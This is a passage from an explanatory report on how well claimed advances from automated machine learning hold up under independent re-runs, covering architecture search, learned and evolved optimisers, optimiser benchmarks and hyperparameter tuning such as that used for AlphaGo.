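Li and Talwalkar then checked whether an outsider could exactly reproduce the 12 papers on new search methods that three leading conferences had published since 2018. Exact reproduction requires the code for both the search and the final training, a record of any extra tuning, and the random seeds. Six papers came with both kinds of code, one with only the final training code, and five with neither. None could be exactly reproduced, because none came with seeds.

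A paper can fail this strict standard and still be right. DARTS failed it, but when Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, they got an error of 2.78% on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 2.76%. They could not reproduce ENAS's published perplexity on text (56.3, where lower is better), even with its released code and final design. The same design scored 58.6 in the DARTS code.

The re-runs show that clever search methods added little to simply testing many options. They don't show that automation failed. A program that tests 700 random designs overnight is as much AutoML as a trained controller is, and it does work that no person would want to do.

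### Why almost any choice was good

White and colleagues' rule for random search is that the best of $k$ random designs will, on average, be in about the top $100/k$ per cent of the search space, so a hundred trials should find something in the top 1%. If nearly all the designs in the space are good, the top 1% is hardly better than the middle, and no search method can gain much.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how little accuracy varies within the DARTS search space. They drew 214 designs at random and fully trained them on CIFAR-10. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy, the best 97.56% and the average 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The published DARTS result corresponds to 97.24%, less than one standard deviation above the random average. They then built a second space from deliberately worse operations, and the average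 fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy seems to come from how people had arranged the cells, which the search could not change.

The training recipe mattered more than the design. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs with a plain recipe and then with a full set of tricks, including cutout, wider layers and 1,500 passes through the data instead of 600. The tricks raised accuracy by more than three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. One random design trained with all the tricks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record. A paper that introduced both a new search method and a better recipe could therefore report a record even if the search had contributed almost nothing to it.

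To remove the effects of the recipe and the space, Yang and colleagues scored eight search methods by their relative improvement over random designs from the same space, trained in the same way:

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of searched designs} - \text{accuracy of random designs}}{\text{accuracy of random designs}}$$

The comparison covered five image datasets and gave 40 results. In 13 of them, the searched designs did worse than random ones. The largest gain was 2.87%. Only PDARTS, a DARTS variant, beat random choice on all five datasets, by 0.2% to 1.2%. Several methods did well on CIFAR-10 and badly elsewhere, perhaps because their inventors had tuned them on CIFAR-10. None of the inventors had reported how long that tuning took.

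All the designs in this table come from the DARTS space:

| How the design was chosen | CIFAR-10 error | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | Liu and colleagues |
| DARTS, repeated | 2.78% | Li and Talwalkar |
| Random search with shared weights, average of six searches | 2.92% | Li and Talwalkar |
| No search, average of 214 random designs | 2.97% | Yang and colleagues |
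| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | Li and Talwalkar |
| Random search, 24 designs | 3.29% | Liu and colleagues |

The fourth row would be impossible if the figures were strictly comparable, because an average random design cannot really be better than the best of 24 or of 700. Small differences in how each laboratory trains its networks must account for it, and those differences change the results by as much as the effects the laboratories were trying to measure.

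Chance adds more noise to the rankings. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs twice, changing only the seed. Kendall's tau between the two rankings (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders) was 0.48, so about a quarter of the pairs swapped order. Changing the number of cells in the network, as DARTS does between its search and its final training, moved some designs by 18 places out of 32.

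### Shared weights and bad rankings

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each of four search methods ten times and compared the results with ten designs picked at random. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.48% accuracy, compared with 96.86% for NAO (which learns to predict how well a design will do), 96.76% for ENAS, 96.62% for DARTS and 95.99% for BayesNAS. On Penn Treebank, the random designs did better on average than those found by DARTS and NAO.

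Yu and colleagues concluded that the leading methods perform about as well as random choice, which slightly overstates their evidence. Their significance tests give a probability of about 1% or less that chance alone would produce the leads ENAS and NAO had on photographs. Both searches did beat random choice, but by less than half a percentage point.

They traced much of the problem to shared weights. To find the true ranking of the 32 designs in a tiny text space, they trained each design separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. The ranking from shared weights had a Kendall's tau of almost exactly zero with the true one. In a larger image space the tau was 0.195, which means the shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Other researchers had earlier found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 when they trained the shared weights differently,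 so the damage depends on how the shared weights are trained.

Yu and colleagues found that the same search methods worked when given accurate scores. In the image space, ENAS had a 7% chance of beating random search on the same budget with shared weights, and a 90% chance with accurate scores. NAO's chance rose from 62% to 92%. The search strategies were sound, but the scores they had been learning from were mostly noise. Weight sharing saves computing partly by making the scores less accurate.

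### Benchmarks and checklists

Yu and colleagues could look up true scores because Google researchers and academics had already published NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for every design in one small search space. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes the table as covering 423,624 networks built from three operations. Its creators trained each one on CIFAR-10 for four different lengths of time, three times each, for a total of just over five million trained networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computing at 120 TPU-years. Anybody can now test a search method by looking up scores, and repeat the test hundreds of times on a laptop.

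A good search has some room to improve on random search in this space. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search reached 93.66% accuracy on average after training 2,000 designs, while a perfect search would reach 94.18%. White and colleagues also report that random search does poorly in some large spaces. The finding that random choice is nearly as good as search applies to the narrow, carefully built spaces that most early papers used.

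Researchers can tune their methods to a single table, so more tables followed. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers 15,625 designs on three datasets and compares ten search methods on equal terms. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) provides one interface to 25 combinations of search space and dataset. All of these tables cover small networks and fixed lists of operations, because training every design in a large space would take too much compute.

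Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter drew up a reporting checklist, *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They recommend comparing search methods with both random sampling and random search. Random sampling picks one design at random, which shows how good the search space is. Random search tests many random designs and keeps the best, which shows whether a cleverer strategy was needed.

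The first of these matters again now that language models have started to build search spaces. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, evolution and random search each came first on three of six tasks in the space the system had built, while a gradient-based method came first on none. The paper attributes this to a high density of strong candidates in the space. In 2018 the same pattern would have meant that the credit belonged to the people who designed the space, but here an AI system had helped to design it.

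### Transformer changes in other people's code

A design can also fail outside the code base in which its inventors tested it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) put dozens of published changes to the Transformer into one Google code base and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. They trained each version on the same web text with the same settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarising and answering questions. For translation, they trained each version from scratch on a standard English-to-German dataset. The unmodified Transformer had 223 million weights, and the modified versions had to match it in either weights or amount of arithmetic as far as possible.

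In an independent re-run, the Evolved Transformer scored 26.58 BLEU on English-to-German translation, the task behind its original success, while the standard Transformer scored 26.62. It did better on language understanding (73.67 against 71.66) and much worse on summarising (10.76 against 17.78). It needed 11% less arithmetic but completed 12% fewer training steps per second, so the efficiency that had been its main advantage did not make training faster.

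Narang and colleagues trained every design with the same settings, which would make a design that needs different ones look worse than it is. They argue that a useful change should not be so sensitive to the settings. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the standard model. To catch errors in their reimplementations, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all approved it.

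Many of the changes that did help either were small, such as a different activation function (the simple formula that a network applies to each number between layers), or made the model larger or slower. Others had been developed in the same code base that Narang and colleagues used, which is worrying because it suggests that a gain can depend on details of the surrounding program that no paper mentions.

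Humans invented nearly all of these changes, so failure to carry over is normal in architecture research and not a special defect of machine-found designs. If an automated researcher is judged by how many of its discoveries hold up in re-runs, its rate should be compared with the rate for human researchers, which is low.

It has stayed low. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer changes in a model with 1.2 billion weights, scoring each by its average accuracy on 12 tasks. They trained the unmodified model with three seeds to see how much the average moves by chance. Six changes seemed to help. But if 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking useful, the chance that at least one will is

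$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%.$$

After a correction for this, two changes remained. A 3-billion-parameter model with one of them then failed to train with any of the three seeds.

One of the other four was squared ReLU, an activation function from Primer, the design Google's search found in 2021. It raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 48.8%, too little to pass the corrected test. At 3 billion weights the gain was 0.9 points, though from a single training run. These experiments were a hard test of Primer because the unmodified model already used SwiGLU, a hand-designed activation function that had done well in Narang's comparison, and because Zhao and colleagues did not try Primer's other changes. The results are compatible with a small real benefit, but they don't support a gain anywhere near the fourfold speed-up that the Primer paper reported.

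### The dispute over chip layouts

The longest argument about an AI-made advance concerns chip design, including the design of the TPUs on which Google trains its models. Early in designing a chip, engineers decide where to place large blocks such as memory. Google's *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described a program that learns to do this, and compared it with human experts, an academic tool called RePlAce, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps all those that help, plus a shrinking share of those that don't. *Nature* published the work in 2021, with the claim that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts.

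The critics mainly objected that the comparison was unfair to older methods. An unpublished study inside Google found in 2022 that well-implemented annealing did better than Google's system, and academic researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after rebuilding some of its unreleased parts.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the academics had not run the published method. They said the re-run left out pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips. By Google's figures for one public test chip, the program needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it got in 6 hours with it. The re-run also, they said, used 26 processes to gather experience where the *Nature* work had used 512, used half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on chips with older technology. Goldie and colleagues reported that an internal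 committee had found the unpublished study's claims unsupported by its experiments, and that the journal had reviewed the *Nature* paper again and upheld it in an addendum in September 2024. By then Google had used the program's layouts in three generations of TPU, for 10 blocks in the first and 25 in the third.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since revised their study to meet most of these objections. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, 256 gathering processes, twice the recommended number of training rounds, and 7-nanometre test chips. They also improved their annealing program. They report that annealing and human experts still produce better layouts than Google's program, and that annealing uses far less computing.

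As of November 2025, they still could not obtain all of Google's data and code, and they list the benefits of pre-training and the method's performance on larger chips as open questions. The best available evidence on public test cases favours the older method, annealing. Google's use of its program in real chips is good evidence that the layouts work, but does not show that annealing would have done worse on the same blocks. Google reports that the program beat two commercial tools in a blind internal comparison in 2020, but the tools' licences forbid it to publish the details. Both sides also have interests at stake. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method, and they point out that Igor Markov, a prominent critic and co-author of the unpublished study, worked for a company that sells competing software.

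### What a re-run can establish

The most informative re-run of a claimed AI-made advance replaces the AI with something simple, such as random choice, and keeps everything else the same. If the result hardly changes, the AI was not the reason for it. Li and Talwalkar's study took this form, and the same test would work equally well on a language model that proposes experiments.

Such a test determines who or what deserves credit for a gain, but a self-improvement threshold also has to consider how much the gain speeds up AI research. A large gain from random search speeds up research as much as the same gain from a brilliant idea. A system can also show real skill at research and still produce a design that nobody uses.

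Independent re-runs are also slow. Results for Zoph and Le's text cell came in less than a year, but a broad test of the Evolved Transformer took two years to appear, and the chip dispute was in its sixth year when Cheng and colleagues last reported. Li and Talwalkar's experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars, although the networks were small even by 2019 standards. No outside group could repeat a search that involved training today's largest models. A threshold that required independent confirmation would therefore be triggered long after the event. The developer has the code, the seeds and the computing power, so it could run the comparison with random choice while the work was still going on.

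## Learned optimisers: claims and independent tests

A learned optimiser replaces the rule that trains a neural network, whereas architecture search changes only the network's structure. Every neural network needs a training rule, so a better one could speed up nearly all AI research. After ten years of work, learned optimisers can train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, but rules that people wrote have won all of the most careful independent comparisons.

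### A training rule with weights of its own

Adam, the usual hand-written rule, keeps two running averages for each weight $w$ in a network. One, $m_t$, averages recent gradients $g_t$ (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight), and the other, $v_t$, averages their squares. At each step Adam computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A learned optimiser puts the output of a small neural network $u$, which has its own weights $\phi$, in place of the formula:

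$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u(g_t, m_t, v_t, \dots;\,\phi)$$

Finding good values for $\phi$ is called meta-training. It is an outer loop like the others in AutoML. The program uses the optimiser to train a network for $T$ steps, adds up the losses along the way, adjusts $\phi$ to make the total smaller, and repeats this on other tasks:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(w_t)\right]$$

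Here $\ell$ is the loss on a task drawn from a collection, and $w_t$ is the state of the network after $t$ steps. Some methods count only the final loss.

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network with two layers of 20 units as an optimiser. They applied the same network separately to every weight, with a separate memory for each, so that it could train models of any size. They trained the optimiser with Adam. On a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits, it beat Adam and three other hand-written rules, all four with tuned learning rates. It also worked on a network twice as wide, on one with an extra layer, and on runs of 200 steps instead of 100. It no longer worked well when they changed the digit network's activation function from the sigmoid, a smooth curve, to ReLU, which sets negative numbers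 to zero.

Andrychowicz and colleagues did not regard specialisation as a defect. They cited a theorem that no algorithm beats random choice on average across one broad class of problems, so an algorithm can do better only by specialising in some of them. A learned optimiser is useful in practice only if the problems it specialises in include those people will later want to solve.

### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to achieve this with scale. For each block of weights in a model, their optimiser runs a recurrent network with 512 units. This network takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and outputs the weights of a second, tiny network with two layers of four units. The second network computes the update for each individual weight, and has to be tiny because it runs once for every weight at every step.

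A program generated the meta-training tasks by varying the type of model, the dataset and the settings. The tasks included image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies, which make small random changes to $\phi$, complete a training run with each, and move $\phi$ toward the changes that gave a lower final loss. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months. That is about 122,000 chip-days, more than five times the usual figure for Zoph and Le's architecture search, though the two used different chips. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put the computation at about ten times that used to train GPT-3.

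Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They measured speed by how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83, more than four times faster on about half, and more than sixteen times faster on 14%. In a single run without tuning, it also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials on each.

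On larger tasks, the advantage shrank or disappeared. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of six tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs near or above 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-written rule that used a quarter as much data per step. Metz and colleagues reported these failures themselves.

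### The re-test of VeLO

A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues in Edinburgh examined whether the 4,000 TPU-months had been worthwhile. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), they compared VeLO with five hand-written rules on four MLCommons tasks: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans, classifying photographs and predicting properties of molecules. They left the hand-written rules at default settings, which should have favoured VeLO. For each task, they measured how long each optimiser took to reach a set target on the training data and another on the validation data.

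| Optimiser | Training targets reached (of 4) | Training speed score | Validation targets reached (of 4) | Validation speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 1 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, set for a run 25% shorter | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.74 |

A score of 1 means the optimiser was the fastest on every task. Adam was the fastest to all four training targets, and VeLO reached only one of them. VeLO was designed to lower the training loss, so this is a clear failure to generalise. Part of the reason is that VeLO's steps take longer. On the advertising task, a step took 1.48 seconds with VeLO and 1.07 with NAdamW. The original speed-ups were measured in steps, so they left out this extra time.

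VeLO did better on validation than the overall verdict by Rezk and colleagues suggests, reaching three of the four targets, more than any hand-written rule. They attribute this partly to overfitting, since an optimiser that fits the training data less well can do better on new data. That may be right, but VeLO would still have been a good choice for someone who wanted a usable model without tuning. The advantage disappears with tuning. On the photographs, a run with tuned settings reached 77.5% validation accuracy, compared with 72.9% for VeLO.

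Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to set the number of training steps in advance. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertisements, and with 75% of that number it did the opposite.

The re-test covers only four tasks, but it undermines the case for using so much computation on meta-training. VeLO could make up for that computation only by saving computation on a great many new tasks, but its largest savings came on tasks similar to its training tasks.

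### Why learned optimisers fail outside their training range

A larger model can produce gradients and activations of sizes that never came up in meta-training. Adam's formula gives it some protection, because if every gradient becomes a thousand times larger, $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ both grow a thousandfold and the update stays almost the same. An ordinary neural network used as an optimiser lacks this protection unless somebody builds it in. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO on a language model with 100 million weights, many runs broke down because the model's activations grew until they exceeded the computer's numerical precision. Shrinking the weights slightly at each step fixed this but added a setting to tune.

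Longer runs cause trouble because the best behaviour depends on how much time is left. Lowering the learning rate usually makes the loss fall quickly but slows later progress, and an optimiser trained on short runs can learn to lower it too soon. VeLO has a learned schedule, and its loss often falls sharply just before the planned end. This makes it hard to continue training afterwards, which developers often want to do. In 52% of 620 tests, letting VeLO run past the planned end gave the worst result of five options.

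A learned optimiser can fail completely on kinds of task that were not in its training. VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a controller for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot walked less well than with Adam under one training method, and learned only to stand still under another.

Meta-training requires many thousands of training runs, so each run has to use little compute, and the optimiser then has to work on models far larger than any it was trained on. Researchers could stack copies of a cell found by architecture search to build a larger network, but a learned optimiser has no equivalent step, because its behaviour late in a long run depends on everything it did earlier.

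### Cheaper learned optimisers in 2026

Moudgil and colleagues made the problem easier by handing part of it back to people. Their optimiser, Celo2, learns only the direction of each update, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam. They also rescale every update to a standard size, which lowered the validation loss of a small language model from 3.96 to 3.81. Meta-training used four collections of pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and took 4.5 GPU-hours, about 650,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO's. Celo2 nevertheless trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its practice tasks, and outperformed both VeLO and AdamW. (AdamW is Adam with a small pull of every weight toward zero, called weight decay.)

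Celo2 also borrows from Muon, a rule that Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024. Muon treats the averaged gradients for each layer as a matrix $M$ and replaces it with

$$M(M^{\top}M)^{-1/2},$$

which keeps the directions in the matrix but makes them all equally strong. VeLO could not have found this operation. Apart from summary statistics, its tiny network works on one weight at a time, while Muon's update for each weight depends on all the others in the matrix. Like attention in the early architecture searches, it lay outside the options that people had allowed.

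Moudgil and colleagues tested a version of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in applying this operation to the output of its learned network instead of to a plain average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The plain average did almost as well as the learned network, as the simple substitute did in Li and Talwalkar's test of architecture search, so Muon's hand-designed operation accounts for most of Celo2's performance at this scale. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, about five numbers per weight instead of three.

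Other groups are trying to make learned optimisers work on longer training runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, acknowledge that learned optimisers often cannot compete with Adam and Muon, and attribute this to meta-training on short runs. Their method shifts computation to the longer runs on which an optimiser fails. They report large improvements on language and image tasks after less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimiser with 37,389 weights that spreads its record of past gradients over the whole run, whatever its length. These results all come from the optimisers' inventors, as VeLO's did before the re-test.

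### Searching for rules that people can read

Another approach is to search for a short program instead of training a network. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) took this furthest. Its evolutionary search started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. When tasks required them, it also found a form of learning-rate decay and something like dropout, a standard method of preventing overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network. The search was much less restricted than architecture search, but it mostly found methods that people already knew.

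*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) found something new. Researchers at Google and UCLA searched for optimisers written as short programs, and the result was Lion. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the search started from an existing rule, discarded faulty programs without running them, and tested the survivors in stages. People then helped to simplify the winning program, which contained superfluous steps. What remained was

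$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_t\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay. The sign function turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. Apart from weight decay, Lion therefore moves every weight by the same amount, whether its gradient is huge or tiny. It stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves memory. The researchers reported results as good as or better than Adam's on language models, gains that grew with the amount of data per step, and some cases with no significant gain.

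Because Lion's rule is readable, anybody can copy it in a few lines and see that large gradients cannot make its updates large. But a search that uses short runs can still pick a rule that suits short runs. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports another evolved rule, which combines signs with parts of Adam. Its running averages discount old gradients faster than Adam's do, and the paper suggests that this may help only because each run in the search lasted 500 steps.

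DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2025, is the strongest recent result for automatic discovery. Its rule governs how an agent learns from reward, not how gradients are turned into updates. The rule is a trained network, so people can't read it as they can read Lion. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the first version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a set of Atari games, more than any earlier hand-designed rule. (A score of 1 is roughly human level.) The researchers had used the same games to discover the rule, so its success on other benchmarks, including ProcGen, Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack, is better evidence of a general advance. A second version, discovered on a more varied set of environments, performed even better.

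Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page describes how the rule makes agents predict quantities that no human specified, such as whether a large reward is coming. It concludes that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future. DiscoRL is a better precedent for this than VeLO because its performance improved as its training tasks became more varied, and it also worked on unfamiliar tasks. An independent re-test like the one by Rezk and colleagues would show how well it generalises.

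### Comparisons with equal tuning

Researchers have invented hundreds of optimisers by hand, and most also looked better in their inventors' tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) called this a "cycle of hype and abandonment" and proposed a public benchmark, AlgoPerf, to end it. Entries may change only the training algorithm and are scored on how quickly they train a range of models to fixed targets on identical hardware.

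*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, which had 18 entries, eight tasks and two sets of rules. Under the first set, entrants supplied a range of settings, the organisers drew five combinations at random for each task, and only the fastest counted. Under the second, an entry had to work without outside tuning, and any tuning it did itself counted towards its time. The organisers also tested entries on altered versions of the tasks to catch any that suited only the published ones. Scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each.

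Distributed Shampoo won under the first set of rules, training about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW. Like Muon, Shampoo treats each layer's gradients as a matrix. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the second set of rules. It averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule. It was about 8% faster than the baseline, which no other entry without tuning beat. People designed both winners, and none of the scored entries was a learned optimiser, although VeLO was meant for exactly the conditions in the second set of rules.

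The next round also had no learned optimisers. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, autumn 2026) reported results for 13 entries on nine tasks, with a single fixed group of settings for each entry. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. AdEMAMix, a newer method, came second, but its new component needed 500,000 steps to come fully into effect and every run was much shorter, so the entry was really a well-tuned AdamW. Two versions of Muon came sixth and tenth. Lion, the only entry found by program search, came eleventh and reached four of the nine targets.

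These rankings reflect the chosen settings as well as the rules. Most of the gap between the two versions of Muon came from their settings. In a separate experiment, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 groups of settings for each of four optimisers. By their measure, Muon was about 30% faster than NAdamW with the best group for each task, but slightly slower with one group for all tasks. Lion's low ranking therefore shows that it is hard to use without tuning, but it may not be a bad rule.

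Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, removed this source of confusion for language models by tuning each optimiser separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped. They repeated this for models of several sizes and different amounts of data, then used the trend to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. They defined the speed-up as

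$$\frac{\text{data AdamW needs to reach a given loss}}{\text{data the other optimiser needs to reach it}}.$$

Inventors had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, and occasionally 3. When all were tuned equally, no optimiser exceeded 1.4. The best were Muon and other hand-designed rules that treat gradients as matrices, which reached about 1.3 times for models with up to 520 million weights. At 1.2 billion weights, their speed-up fell to about 1.1 times, and the models did no better on ten standard tests. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, though it fell further behind as models grew. The search that produced Lion had therefore found a useful rule that saves memory and performs nearly as well as AdamW, but not a faster way to train.

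Wen and colleagues tested models with at most 1.2 billion weights. They extrapolate that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion, but this trend may not continue, since the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues produced a different ranking, probably because it used less data per step and tuned the optimisers differently.

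The equal-tuning study also casts some doubt on Celo2's lead over AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues tried learning rates for AdamW only up to 0.001, while Wen and colleagues generally found that values between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for models with 520 million weights. The set-ups differ, so this does not prove the comparison was unfair, but a wider range would have been a better test.

The largest speed-up that Wen and colleagues found came from tuning AdamW's learning rate. Many papers had compared new optimisers with AdamW at a learning rate copied from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, changing that rate made AdamW about twice as fast, a larger gain than any new optimiser achieved over a well-tuned AdamW. Finding a better learning rate is the most routine job in AutoML, and a program using 2012 methods could have done it.

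## What practitioners use: automatic tuning and the products of search

Automatic tuning of training settings is the most widely used branch of AutoML. Google runs it as a company-wide service, and DeepMind used it to strengthen AlphaGo before the match against Lee Sedol. Developers of the largest language models can't tune them directly, because each model is too expensive to train more than once, so they tune small models and extrapolate. Fewer products of architecture search are in use. A typical language model today contains one small part found by a search, which people had also found without one.

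### Why random trials beat a grid

In 2012, Bergstra and Bengio repeated a study in which other researchers had tuned small neural networks with seven settings on eight image datasets, using grids of about 100 trials each. Eight trials with randomly chosen settings found networks at least as good as those the grids had found.

Their explanation is that only a few settings matter, so most trials in a grid repeat the same few values of those settings. Between one and four of the seven settings mattered on each of these datasets. The learning rate always did, but the others varied by dataset, so nobody could have designed a good grid in advance. Even a grid with four values for each of four settings requires 256 trials.

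The number of settings does not affect the odds of random search. If good combinations fill 1% of the space, the chance that at least one of $T$ random trials finds one is

$$1 - 0.99^{T},$$

which is 63% after 100 trials and 95% after 300.

Experts still sometimes beat random search when there were more settings to tune. Bergstra and Bengio also tried random search on an older type of network with 32 settings, which experts had tuned using a mix of grid search and judgement. Random search matched the experts on four of seven datasets, beat them on one and did worse on two.

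### Bayesian optimisation and AlphaGo

Random search learns nothing from its own results. The statistical model in Bayesian optimisation, usually a Gaussian process, uses them to give every untested combination $\theta$ a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. The program then tries the combination with the highest expected improvement:

$$EI(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(\theta) - f^{*},\, 0)\big]$$

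Here $f(\theta)$ is the unknown score and $f^{*}$ is usually the best score so far. Suppose the best version of a game-playing program wins 60% of its games. One new combination will almost certainly win 61%, an expected improvement of 1 point. Another is equally likely to win 50% or 66%. Its average is 58%, but its expected improvement is 3 points, because a score below the current best counts as zero improvement. The tuning program therefore tests the second combination first.

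*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind used this method to tune AlphaGo. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, and between three and ten settings at a time controlled that search. The team first tried a grid of values for one setting at a time. Testing a single value took 1,000 games and 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. Testing every combination of those values would have taken about twelve years.

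With Bayesian optimisation, the team needed only 50 games per trial. A win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 games. But the statistical model accounts for this noise and combines evidence from similar trials. The method usually found good settings within a few hundred steps.

According to the paper's abstract, tuning the latest version of AlphaGo before the Lee Sedol match raised its self-play win rate from 50% to 66.5%. In the body, however, the 66.5% figure appears only for tuning how AlphaGo divided its thinking time among moves, playing against a version that always took 30 seconds per move. Tuning the look-ahead settings gave win rates of 63.2% and 64.4% in two rounds of development before the match.

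These gains accumulated because the team started each new version from the settings found for the last one. Automatic tuning also improved the data that the next AI system learned from. AlphaGo's networks learned from games between very fast versions of the program, and tuning strengthened four of these versions by 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points. (A lead of 300 points means winning about 85% of games.) People still designed every version and decided what to tune.

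AlphaGo's developers also learned from the tuner's results. AlphaGo judged positions in two ways, with a neural network and by quickly playing the game out to the end. Hand-tuning the formula that combined the two had failed because the formula's settings depended on each other. The researchers noticed that all the good formulas the tuner found agreed at around move 150, and they rewrote the formula around that point. In later versions, the tuner gave more and more weight to the network, and the team eventually dropped the quick play-outs. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation to tune AlphaGo Zero, the next major version, and reused its settings for AlphaZero.

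Chen and colleagues compared tuned versions with untuned ones. They did not give random search the same number of games, so their results are good evidence for tuning but provide little evidence on whether the Bayesian method was necessary.

### Stopping weak trials early

A tuner can also save computation by dropping weak trials early and giving the rest more training. The standard method is successive halving, although the usual version keeps a third of the combinations each time, not half. With 81 combinations, and one pass through the training data as the unit of cost, the schedule is:

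| Round | Combinations left | Passes for each | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search takes 405 passes, as many as fully training five combinations. Fully training all 81 would take 6,561. If the program resumes each run where it stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to 297.

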